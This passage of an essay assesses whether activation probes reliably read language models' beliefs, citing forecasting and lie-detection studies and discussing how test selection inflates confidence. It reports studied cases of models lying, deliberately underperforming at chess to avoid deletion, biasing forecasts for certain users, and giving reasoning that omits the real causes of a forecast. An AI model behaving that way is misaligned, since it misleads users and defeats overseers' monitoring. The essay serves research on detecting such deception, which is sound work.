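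A second model that gave all five forecasts a confidence of 0.4 would have an ECE of 0, because two of the five were right. Its Brier score would be 0.24, also better than the first model's. But its AUROC would be 0.5, compared with 0.67 for the first model, because it doesn't distinguish between the forecasts.

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, use a papal election among 100 cardinals to show that well-calibrated forecasts can be uninformative. Someone who gives every cardinal a 1 percent chance is perfectly calibrated. Someone who gives 10 percent to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5 percent to each of the rest is less well calibrated but more informative. The second forecaster gets the better Brier score, 0.0085 compared with 0.0099 (lower is better). A low expected calibration error (ECE) is therefore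 impressive only alongside a good AUROC.

### Probes on forecasting models

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model's forecasts would turn out right. Their main model was Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B further trained in forecasting. They also used two general-purpose GLM models of different sizes, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, whose weights they left unchanged.

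The questions came from OpenForesight, a dataset that Chandak, Goel and colleagues built from news reports for *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (2025). One language model wrote up to three questions about each of roughly 248,000 articles, and another discarded any question that its article didn't clearly settle. This left about 52,000 training questions, most of which have a name or place of one to three words as the answer. The prompt usually includes several news articles, all published at least a month before the question resolved.

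The test questions concern events between May and August 2025. The researchers already had the answers, but Qwen3's weights were final by April 2025, so the events were still in the future for Eternis-Forecaster. This is less certain for GLM-4.7-Flash, a newer model whose training data may include news from the test period.

Most probes described so far read one activation. Sarfati and colleagues' probes instead pool activations from every token of the prompt and the model's written reasoning, in one of three ways:

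- Mean pooling takes the plain average.
- Attention pooling takes a weighted average and learns which tokens deserve more weight.
- Covariance pooling compresses each activation into two lists of 64 numbers, multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other, and averages the products over all tokens. This captures which features of the activations tend to rise and fall together.

For Eternis-Forecaster, covariance pooling at layer 21 of 36 worked best. Sarfati and colleagues tested that probe on ten forecasts for each of 302 questions and compared it with the probability the model stated at the end of its answer. The table also gives their results for the GLM models.

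| Model | Probe's AUROC | Stated confidence's AUROC | Probe's ECE | Stated confidence's ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.756 | 0.758 | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.768 | 0.669 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.783 | 0.691 | 0.102 | 0.255 |

The probes were better calibrated than the models' stated confidence in all three models. When Eternis-Forecaster's stated confidence was about 0.93, it was right only 70 percent of the time, and at 0.75 it was right 44 percent of the time. The probe was also better calibrated on questions from two other news sources. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.064 on Sky Sports questions and 0.140 on Al Jazeera questions, compared with 0.089 and 0.178 for stated confidence.

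For Eternis-Forecaster, though, the probe was no better than the stated confidence at telling right forecasts from wrong ones. The gain came entirely from better-calibrated probabilities. A researcher could get much of that gain without a probe by using past forecasts to correct the model's stated confidence, for example from 0.93 to about 0.70. Sarfati and colleagues compared the forecasting probes only with the uncorrected stated confidence, so it is unclear how much of the improvement required access to activations.

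The GLM probes ranked forecasts better than the models' stated confidence did. Some of GLM-4.7-Flash's reasoning contained a draft of the answer. On the 423 forecasts without this problem, the probe's AUROC was 0.055 higher than that of the stated confidence, with a 95 percent interval that included zero. For GLM-4.5-Air, the difference was 0.110 after a similar check, and the interval excluded zero. This is the study's best evidence that activations hold information about a forecast that is missing from the stated probability.

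Sarfati and colleagues work for Goodfire, which sells tools for studying models' internals, and Eternis, which made the forecasting model. Both companies benefit from a favourable result. Goodfire's research software, Silico, ran the experiments with human feedback.

### What the forecasting probes detect

The probes predict whether the model's answer will turn out right. A high reading on the Ukrainian question would mean that the model probably named the right person, but it wouldn't show whom the model expects. As with the code probes, much of the score could come from detecting which questions are easy.

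Two of the study's results suggest this. A probe that used activations only up to the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, already had an AUROC of about 0.76. At that point all ten forecasts for a question share the same activations, so the probe gives them all the same score. The model was also right 86 to 94 percent of the time when the news articles mentioned the correct answer, but only 26 to 33 percent of the time when they didn't.

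For a rough estimate of how much the articles could contribute, suppose that a tenth of the prompts mention the answer, and that the model is right on 90 percent of these and 30 percent of the rest. A probe that detected only whether the prompt mentioned the answer would have an AUROC of about 0.62. This is well below 0.756, so the actual probe must also use something else, but the articles' possible contribution isn't negligible.

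Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, separated a probe's ability to detect which factual questions a model knows from its ability to tell right from wrong answers to the same question. Their linear probe read the activation between a model's reasoning and its answer. On trivia, its AUROC for Qwen3-14B was 0.948 when they pooled all answers, but averaged 0.650 when they compared only answers to the same question. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score worked about as well as choosing the model's most common answer. They conclude that the probe mainly detects which questions the model knows.

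They also examined multiple-choice questions where Qwen3-14B gave the same wrong answer however they ordered the options. Its accuracy on them was 4 percent, but a probe trained on such questions still gave its answers an average score of 0.67. If a model is confidently wrong about a policy question, such as how congestion charges affect shops, this kind of probe is unlikely to reveal the error.

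### Testing the written reasoning

Sarfati and colleagues also used the probes to check whether a model's written reasoning reflects the evidence behind its forecast. They removed one news article at a time from the prompts for 354 questions and measured how much the forecast probability, the reasoning and the probe's reading changed.

Across 1,303 removals, changes in the reasoning only weakly tracked changes in the forecast, with a rank correlation of 0.22. (A value of 1 would mean that larger changes in the reasoning always went with larger changes in the forecast, and 0 would mean no such tendency.) The forecast moved by more than 5 percentage points in 460 cases, and in 107 of these (23 percent) the reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance. The measure of change in the reasoning combines word overlap with similarity in spelling, so it could miss a short but important edit.

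Adding false evidence had more visible effects. Sarfati and colleagues inserted one misleading article, written by Claude Sonnet, into the prompts for each of 489 questions. The model adopted the article's claim and cited the article on 81 percent of questions, and adopted the claim without mentioning the article on only 2.5 percent.

Across both experiments, changes in the probe's reading had a rank correlation of 0.57 with changes in the forecast and moved in the same direction in 84 percent of cases. In the 107 cases where the reasoning text gave no indication of the change, the probe's reading still moved in the right direction 78.5 percent of the time. The 0.57 covers all 1,792 cases, while the reasoning text's 0.22 covers only the removals, so comparing them doesn't show how far the probe outperforms the reasoning text on the same cases.

 

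These tests show that the probe's reading responds to evidence, but not that it would reveal a forecast the model was hiding, although Sarfati and colleagues call it a lie detector. The model's answer openly gave the changed forecast each time, and only its reasoning left out the cause. Someone who ran the prompt with and without the article would have seen the change without a probe. A probe that had merely learned to predict the model's stated probability would also do well on these tests.

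Sarfati and colleagues also made a larger model, Eternis-Forecaster 32B, answer without reasoning. It gave the answer it most often reached with reasoning on 67 percent of test questions, and its accuracy was only 1.9 percentage points lower. So for short questions with relevant articles in the prompt, much of the forecast is in place before the reasoning starts, which makes it easier to know where to probe.

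### Transfer to forecasting remains untested

The argument from checkable domains holds only if a probe trained on code or mathematics also works on the open world. Sarfati and colleagues instead trained their forecasting probes on forecasts that had already resolved. Their success shows that probes can read a signal about forecasts from activations, but not that this signal has the same form as the one for programs.

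Two other parts of the study only resemble such a test. An appendix covers transfer for GLM-4.7-Flash, but it compares probes trained and tested on prompts with different formats of news context, and all the prompts are forecasting questions. For mathematics, Sarfati and colleagues trained separate probes on about 4,000 problems and tested them on harder competition problems.

On the competition problems, the probe for the original Qwen3-8B had an AUROC of 0.894, against 0.752 for a measure based on the probabilities the model gave its own words. Its ECE was 0.083, against 0.270 for the best alternative. For a version of the model trained for calibration, the probe still ranked answers better (AUROC 0.929 against 0.865), but the model's stated confidence, once corrected using past results, had the lower ECE (0.125 against 0.143). This supports the suspicion that correcting the stated confidence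 could account for much of the forecasting gain.

Xi and colleagues ran the closest thing to the missing test, though in the opposite direction. They trained a probe on trivia questions, froze it, and applied it to the mathematics problems in MATH-500. The probe ranked the model's answers well, with an AUROC of 0.864 against 0.638 for the model's stated confidence. But its scores were too poorly calibrated to use as probabilities, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.398 against 0.045 for the stated confidence.

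Xi and colleagues attribute the poor calibration to the difference between the model's accuracy on the trivia (73 percent) and on the mathematics (94 percent). That difference alone would explain a calibration error of about 0.21, roughly half of what they found, so the activations had probably shifted too. A probe trained on mathematics could also be poorly calibrated on forecasts, since Eternis-Forecaster gets only about 37 percent of them right.

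The good ranking conflicts with the near-chance scores that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got when they applied a direction trained on trivia questions to mathematical word problems. They read the activation before the model started to answer, whereas Xi and colleagues read it after the model had finished reasoning. By then the model may have detected whether its calculation had gone well. The model can't check its reasoning about a policy forecast in the same way.

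### The missing experiment

A direct test would start by training a probe to tell true from false claims about programs and mathematics, such as "this program returns 6 on the input 3". Researchers would choose the probe's layer and pooling method using only code and mathematics, then freeze it. Using forecasts to choose the layer would already fit the probe to the open world.

They would then collect unresolved questions and write several possible answers to each as statements, such as one for each plausible candidate for prime minister. For each statement, they would record the frozen probe's reading and the model's stated probability, and publish both before the event. Comparing statements about the same question would prevent the probe from scoring well just by recognising easy questions.

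Waiting for forecasts to resolve is slow, but Paleka and colleagues call it the gold standard because backtests, which use questions about past events, can leak the outcome. A web page with an old date may have been updated recently, and models sometimes know about events after their official cutoff. Questions written from news reports can also contain shortcuts to the answer. In one such set, even weak classifiers answered more than 80 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly.

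*From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) raises the possibility that GPT-6 models know how questions on Polymarket, a betting site, resolved. The models predicted price changes an hour ahead no less accurately on later markets, where they reported knowing fewer outcomes, so such knowledge may not have helped much with those predictions. Testing models on questions that have not yet resolved would remove this uncertainty.

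After the questions resolved, the researchers would compare the frozen probe's probabilities with those the model states and those from a probe trained on earlier forecasts. The forecast-trained probe shows how much information a probe can read from the activations. The stated probabilities show what a user could have learned by asking the model, and the researchers should correct them using past forecasts to make the comparison fair.

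If the forecast-trained probe had an AUROC of 0.75, a frozen probe that scored 0.72 would support premise 3, at least for questions of this kind, because weights learned from programs would have worked on expectations about the world. A frozen probe that scored 0.52 would count against the premise, because the information would be present in a form that the probe couldn't detect. If both probes scored about 0.5, the model might have no useful expectations, and we would learn little about how it stores any it has.

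A frozen probe could also rank statements well but have a high ECE, as the trivia probe did on mathematics. Correcting its readings would require resolved forecasts, which a user has for elections but not for most questions about a policy's effects.

If the frozen probe only matched the stated probability, it would add nothing for a model that answers honestly. To test whether it helps with a dishonest model, researchers could train a copy to bias its forecasts for certain users, as Mallen and colleagues trained models to give wrong answers when the prompt contained the name "Bob". If the probe reads beliefs, its output for those users should still match the forecasts the model gives everyone else. This would test whether the probe tracks what the model believes, whereas resolved outcomes mainly test whether the probe's forecasts are accurate.

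The experiment would need many questions. With 300 questions, about as many as in OpenForesight's test set, and one graded answer to each, an AUROC of 0.75 would be uncertain by about 0.06 in either direction. With 3,000 questions, it would be uncertain by about 0.02. Asking the model each question ten times would help much less than adding new questions. Questions whose answers depend on the same event, such as an election, also add less information than independent ones.

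### Questions that never resolve

Even a clear success would cover only questions that resolve, and these are an unusual selection. Chandak and colleagues' filters rejected 60 percent of the candidate questions, most often because the article didn't settle the answer unambiguously. They then removed every question with a numerical answer, so the dataset excludes forecasts of how much traffic will fall or how many people will lose their jobs.

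Some of the remaining questions barely require a forecast. One is where the second leg of a football tie between Rangers and Club Brugge will take place. A model can answer if it knows which team hosts that leg and the name of its stadium. A frozen probe might do well on such questions because it detects recall, which earlier tests already covered.

The news also covers events that happened more than events that didn't, and betting sites have more questions on topics that interest their users, such as sport and cryptocurrency prices. Most importantly, researchers who want results soon have to ask about the near future. A probe that works on forecasts a month ahead might fail on forecasts of a congestion charge's effects over ten years, because people would have time to move house, change jobs or vote out the council.

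Conditional forecasts come closer to policy questions. In an example from Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023), forecasters gave Alphabet, Google's parent company, a 56 percent chance of falling below $1 trillion in value if the rival search engine Bing reached 5 percent of the market, and a 44 percent chance if it didn't. Only the forecast whose condition comes true gets a score.

A city could ask for two forecasts of bus ridership, one with a congestion charge and one without. If it introduces the charge, the forecast without it never resolves, so the city can't check the predicted effect of the charge, which is what it wanted to know. Scoring forecasts from many cities, some with a charge and some without, would test both kinds, but cities that introduce a charge may have worse traffic to begin with.

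Decisions based on a probe would make this selection worse. If a developer rejects every plan that a probe flags as likely to disable a camera, only the approved plans will have outcomes. The developer might discover a dangerous plan that the probe missed, but would never find out how many of the rejected plans were harmless.

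## How much does the choice of test domains inflate confidence?

Selection also affects the tests of probes, because researchers decide which subjects to test and which results to publish. The argument's fourth premise, that the tested domains are a fair sample of the intended use, depends on those decisions. Four habits can make a probe look more dependable than it is:

- testing in domains where labels exist
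- reporting the domains in which the probe worked
- choosing the layer and method after trying many
- removing ambiguous questions before the test

### Counting domains instead of questions

The calculation that allowed a failure rate of up to 35 percent after seven successful subjects can also give a lower bound on success. If a probe works in five domains out of five, drawn at random from all those in which people might use it, the 95 percent lower bound on its success rate is

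0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.55

A probe that works in 55 percent of domains would still pass in all five test domains about one time in twenty. One failure among the five would reduce the lower bound on its success rate from 55 to 34 percent. To support a success rate of at least 90 percent by the same standard, the probe would have to work in 29 domains without a failure.

Extra questions about the same domains don't improve the bound. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a study of classifiers for malicious prompts, used about 105,000 prompts from 17 datasets, but for a claim about prompts from a new source, its sample size is closer to 17.

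A probe's scores can vary widely between datasets. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained linear probes to detect deception in Gemma-2-9B, using simple facts preceded by an instruction to be honest or deceptive. On ten test datasets, the standard probe's AUROC averaged 0.689 but ranged from 0.374 to 0.984, with a standard deviation of 0.165.

If the scores follow a bell curve, a 95 percent interval for the average runs from about 0.57 to 0.81, and one for the score on a new dataset runs from about 0.30 to 1.0. Adding transcripts to the existing ten datasets would hardly narrow the second interval. Both intervals are too narrow, because five of the ten datasets come from a single benchmark, MASK, in which models face pressure to lie.

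Testing within a dataset would have hidden the problem. When Natarajan and colleagues trained and tested probes on separate parts of the same dataset, the probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets.

### Why checkable domains aren't a random draw

The 55 percent bound also assumes that the five domains were chosen at random. Researchers choose arithmetic, programming and geography because these subjects have answer keys. Their questions tend to have exact answers that may already appear in the training text, and developers can train models on problems that a computer can grade. A question such as "Will the congestion charge reduce childhood asthma?" has none of these advantages.

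Suppose a tenth of the questions someone cares about are checkable, and a probe reads the model's belief correctly on all of the checkable ones. Without further assumptions, its success rate could be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent on the uncheckable questions, and so anywhere from 10 to 100 percent overall. Narrowing these ranges requires assuming that the two kinds of question are alike in whatever affects the probe.

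Research on lie detection has the same difficulty. To label a statement as a lie, a researcher has to show that the model believes something else, so the test set can contain only lies that another method has already exposed. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) used stylised settings in which the model contradicts beliefs that are easy to measure, to keep their cases unambiguous. They acknowledge that this limits how widely their results apply.

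EleutherAI raised a related concern after competing in Aletheia's Quest, a lie-detection contest held in July 2026. An AI agent on a long task can mislead people by leaving things out or slanting its report, without saying anything clearly false. Such cases are hard to label, and current benchmarks work best on concrete claims.

### Detectors tested on new kinds of lie

*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, August 2026) measured how much a detector's score depends on whether the test covers familiar kinds of lie. Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer whether a reply was a lie. Unlike training a linear probe, fine-tuning changes the model itself, so the results are only indirect evidence about probes.

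The researchers built 12 settings in which models lie. In one, a model acting as a family's publicist denies a relative's criminal conviction. In another, a model plays chess badly because it was told in its instructions that it would be deleted if its rating rose too high. The researchers then trained detectors on half of the lie types and tested the detectors on both halves.

Fine-tuning raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types included in training. On the other types, the AUROC levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the same model without fine-tuning. Neither longer training nor more varied training data closed the gap. Larger models without fine-tuning often did better than the specialised detectors.

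Detectors transferred between settings that were similar on the surface. A detector trained on a model's false denials of an ability with ASCII text also worked on the chess setting, where the model again pretended to be less able than it was. Detectors trained on factual lies didn't work on role-play. A researcher who tested only the first pairing would have reported that lie detection transfers to new domains. A forty-page transport plan looks little like either setting, or like the one-line statements used to train most truth probes.

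The labels were also uncertain. When GPT-5 reviewed the cases with full background information, about a quarter of the labels changed, and for one kind of sycophancy 46 percent were unstable. Wrong labels can lower a good detector's score, but both halves went through the same labelling procedure, so wrong labels don't easily explain the gap between 0.95 and 0.75. Hopkins and colleagues suggest other possible causes. A model may have no access to the reason for its own answer, and playing a role may change what it believes, in which case some answers counted as lies were not lies.

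### Reporting the domains where a probe worked

Suppose a probe works in a share p of the domains that researchers try. They publish every success, but each failure has only a chance q of being published. Readers then see successes in a share

p / (p + q(1 − p))

of published domains. If the probe works in half of all domains and one failure in five reaches print, the published success rate is 83 percent.

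Results from the contest show how misleading it can be to report only one success. EleutherAI lists scores for one of the organisers' linear probes on two datasets, each with lies from three families of models. The probe's AUROC was 0.989 on lies by Qwen models in one dataset, but its average over all six combinations of dataset and model family was 0.632.

Researchers also tend to collect less data on methods that fail. Wang and colleagues tried linear truth probes in two of their five settings, got poor results and dropped the method, so their work doesn't show how the probes would perform in the other three. They warn that the probes might have done better with more development.

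The choice of tests can also make probes look worse than they are. EleutherAI built 28 deliberately varied sets of examples, and each of the five linear probes it tested ranked lies as less deceptive than honest replies on at least one set. Clymer and colleagues, and von Klinski and colleagues, also built tests designed to mislead detectors. Failing such a test reveals a weakness, but the failure rate on tests chosen for their difficulty is no better an estimate of how probes will do on policy questions than the success rate on easy tests.

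### Choosing a layer and method after many trials

Two EleutherAI researchers used coding agents to build and test about 290 versions of their detectors in roughly a month. Testing that many versions can raise the best score through luck alone. If 290 independent detectors only guessed, the best would have an AUROC of about 0.58 on 400 transcripts, half of them lies, and about 0.52 on 10,000 transcripts.

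More transcripts reduce this kind of luck, but a detector can also rank first because it happens to suit the datasets in the trial. EleutherAI trained more than ten versions of a linear probe. Often a version did well on the development data, then dropped towards chance or reversed on the contest's held-out data. Two entries near the top of the leaderboard could differ in score by a few thousandths and behave very differently on an unfamiliar kind of deception.

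*How well do truth probes generalise*, an earlier comparison that was online by May 2024, reported more optimistic results. It tested 1,440 probes on Llama-2-13b-chat, one for each combination of eight fitting methods, 18 datasets and ten layers. Each probe's accuracy on a dataset was scored as a share of the best accuracy any probe reached on it. From layer 13 onwards, 36 percent of the probes recovered more than 80 percent of that best accuracy on datasets they hadn't trained on.

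The 36 percent figure leaves out the three earliest layers, where probes did poorly. If none of those probes passed the 80 percent mark, the share across all ten layers is about 25 percent. The mark is also uneven, because it doesn't subtract the accuracy that guessing would achieve. On a two-way choice, a probe needs 76 percent accuracy to pass when the best accuracy is 95 percent, but when the best is 62 percent it needs just under 50 percent, which guessing would achieve.

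The best probe recovered 92.8 percent on average. It was chosen on one set of questions and scored on another, which guards against picking a probe that did well on particular questions by luck. But both sets came from the same 18 datasets, so the choice drew on every domain in the comparison. Many other combinations did nearly as well, so the selection probably didn't raise the score much.

Natarajan and colleagues measured the effect of selection directly. They trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and ways of averaging tokens. The wording of the instructions explained 70.6 percent of the variation in scores, and the layer only 2.7 percent. They then compared three ways of choosing a probe by its average AUROC over the ten datasets:

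| Choice of probe | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Standard instructions | 0.689 |
| One probe, chosen on separate validation examples | 0.721 |
| A different probe for each dataset, chosen after seeing the results | 0.797 |

The improvement is 0.108 with hindsight and 0.032 without it. Even the smaller figure may be too high, because the validation examples came from three of the ten test datasets.

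Natarajan and colleagues attribute the gap to real differences between kinds of deception, and they have some evidence. When they split each dataset in two, the best of 16 probes on one half was also the best on the other half 45 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent by chance. On artificial datasets, the probe aimed at a particular kind of deception ranked among the top three for that kind in 8 of 16 cases, compared with 3 by chance. Someone who knows what kind of deception to expect could therefore benefit from a specialised probe, but there is no similar guide for choosing a probe to read a model's beliefs about traffic policy.

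Poor training choices can also make a method look worse than it is. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports a median AUROC of 0.814 for its own linear probe and 0.944 for logistic regression set up as in earlier research, although both methods are linear. It attributes the lower score to training settings that suited probes with many more parameters. A failed transfer test may therefore reflect poor fitting rather than a missing signal.

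### Ambiguous questions and easy tests

Researchers have good reason to remove ambiguous questions, because nobody can grade them. A commenter on *how well do truth probes generalise* points out that TruthfulQA, a popular set of questions about misconceptions, includes "Are you conscious?" and treats one of the answers as correct. Removing such questions avoids arbitrary labels but makes the test less like questions about policy.

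The effect on a score can be large. Suppose a probe is right on 95 percent of clear questions and 60 percent of ambiguous ones that experts could settle with enough time. If 30 percent of the original questions are ambiguous, removing them raises the probe's accuracy from 84.5 to 95 percent. If 80 percent of policy questions are ambiguous, its accuracy on policy is 67 percent. (These figures are invented.)

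Some filters also exclude questions on which the model has no firm view. In one of their settings, Wang and colleagues kept only questions that Claude Sonnet 3.7 answered correctly when asked neutrally and incorrectly when the user hinted at a harmful purpose. The model therefore probably knew the answers to the questions they kept.

The remaining tests may be so easy that bad probes do as well as good ones. In *Rift*, the probe transferred perfectly between geography, science and history, but each subject had only 12 facts. By the same calculation as for the five domains, 12 successes out of 12 are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78 percent on such facts. The AUROC was also at least 0.965 at every layer tested. Almost any probe passes a test like that, including one that detects only the role-play template that all the lies shared.

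In a harder test from the same study, probes trained on one model's role-play lies had to detect lies that a different model told in a bluffing game, or the reverse. The average AUROC was 0.821, which is lower than 1.000 but better evidence of transfer, because a probe that recognised only the template would have failed.

In the contest, a language model that read only the transcripts averaged 0.961 on one of the two datasets and about 0.56 on the other. A high score on the easier dataset is therefore weak evidence that a probe has found anything a careful reader couldn't see.

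### What a shift does to a decision

Suppose that one in ten of the plans that reach a city council would do serious harm, and that a probe flags plans that the model expects to be harmful. For simplicity, suppose that the model's expectations are right. In tests, the probe flagged 90 percent of harmful plans and 5 percent of harmless ones. On real plans, which differ from the test cases, it flags 60 percent of harmful plans and 40 percent of harmless ones. For 1,000 plans, the results are:

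| | Rates as tested | Rates after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful plans flagged | 90 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Harmless plans flagged | 45 of 900 | 360 of 900 |
| Chance that a flagged plan is harmful | 90/135 = 67% | 60/420 = 14% |
| Chance that an unflagged plan is harmful | 10/865 = 1% | 40/580 = 7% |

A flag multiplies the odds of harm by the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate. This ratio is 0.90/0.05 = 18 at the tested rates, but only 0.60/0.40 = 1.5 after the shift.

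Suppose that approving a harmful plan does the city four times as much damage as rejecting a harmless one, and count rejecting a harmless plan as a loss of 1. Without a probe, the council does best to approve everything, for a loss of 100 × 4 = 400. If the probe works as it did in testing, rejecting the flagged plans reduces the loss to 45 + 10 × 4 = 85. After the shift, the same policy leads to a loss of 360 + 40 × 4 = 520, which is worse than using no probe.

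This shift is similar to one measured in practice. If the probe's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, the two pairs of rates correspond to AUROCs of about 0.98 and 0.64. Natarajan and colleagues' probes scored at least 0.993 on most datasets when trained on those datasets, and the standard probe averaged 0.689 on datasets it wasn't trained on.

Even if the probe had a good AUROC on the new cases, the council would need a suitable cut-off. In EleutherAI's results, one probe had an AUROC of 0.950 on a set of Qwen transcripts but a balanced accuracy of only 0.635, because its cut-off was in the wrong place.

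The council could notice some shifts without labels. At the tested rates, the probe should flag 13.5 percent of plans, but after the shift it flags 42 percent. Either the tested rates no longer hold or about 44 percent of the plans are harmful, which the council might find hard to believe. Wang and colleagues did a similar check on their lie classifiers, which were prompted models, not probes. Most of them flagged around 5 percent of ordinary chat replies. But a normal flag rate doesn't prove that a probe works, since one that flagged 13.5 percent of plans at random would also pass.

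The council can also allow for its doubts in advance. If it thinks the tested rates have a 55 percent chance of holding and the shifted rates a 45 percent chance, a flag raises the probability of harm from 10 to about 29 percent. The 55 percent is the lower bound from five successes in five random domains, so a council that doubts the draw was random should use a lower figure.

### Starting where labels exist

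Research has to begin where labels exist. Failures there are useful, because a probe that can't handle new kinds of simple lie is a poor candidate for use on policy questions. This justifies starting with the available domains, but not treating them as a random sample. Researchers can also choose checkable domains that are more like policy. For example, long reports about past projects with measured results would add more information than another set of facts about cities.

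Researchers can get a more realistic score by holding out whole domains. *When Benchmarks Lie* held out each dataset in turn and also ran ordinary cross-validation, which puts examples from every dataset in both training and testing. Eleven of its 17 datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so under ordinary cross-validation a classifier could label their prompts correctly just by recognising the dataset. Pooled AUROC has a similar flaw because, as *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) shows, it mixes ranking between problems with ranking within them.

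The held-out domains also have to be dissimilar from the training domains. Hopkins and colleagues' results suggest holding out the chess and ASCII settings together, since training on one helps with the other. A probe trained jointly on every domain, like the one Ying and colleagues built, has no held-out domain left to test it on.

Researchers can avoid choosing in hindsight by fixing the layer, method, cut-off and definition of success before they look at a new domain. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) follows part of this procedure. For each of five models, the study used cross-validation to compare layers, four ways of pooling tokens and three penalty strengths, then tested the best combination on 152 separate code samples. The probes were 72 to 77 percent accurate, while the models' own yes-or-no answers were near chance. Because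 the samples came from the same collection as the training data, the study shows how to choose a method fairly but doesn't test whether it works in a new domain.

Contest organisers can enforce the same discipline by keeping the final test data secret, as they did in Aletheia's Quest. EleutherAI also wrote down hypotheses before many of its trial submissions, so that it couldn't change the question after seeing a surprising score.

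Publishing failures would let readers calculate the bounds for themselves. They need to know how many domains the researchers tried, how many methods they compared and how every probe did in every domain. Five successes are much weaker evidence if the probe failed in another five domains. Researchers who remove ambiguous questions could also report how many they removed and what scores the probe gave them. Even without labels, readers could then see whether the probe was as confident about questions that nobody could answer as about the ones in the test.
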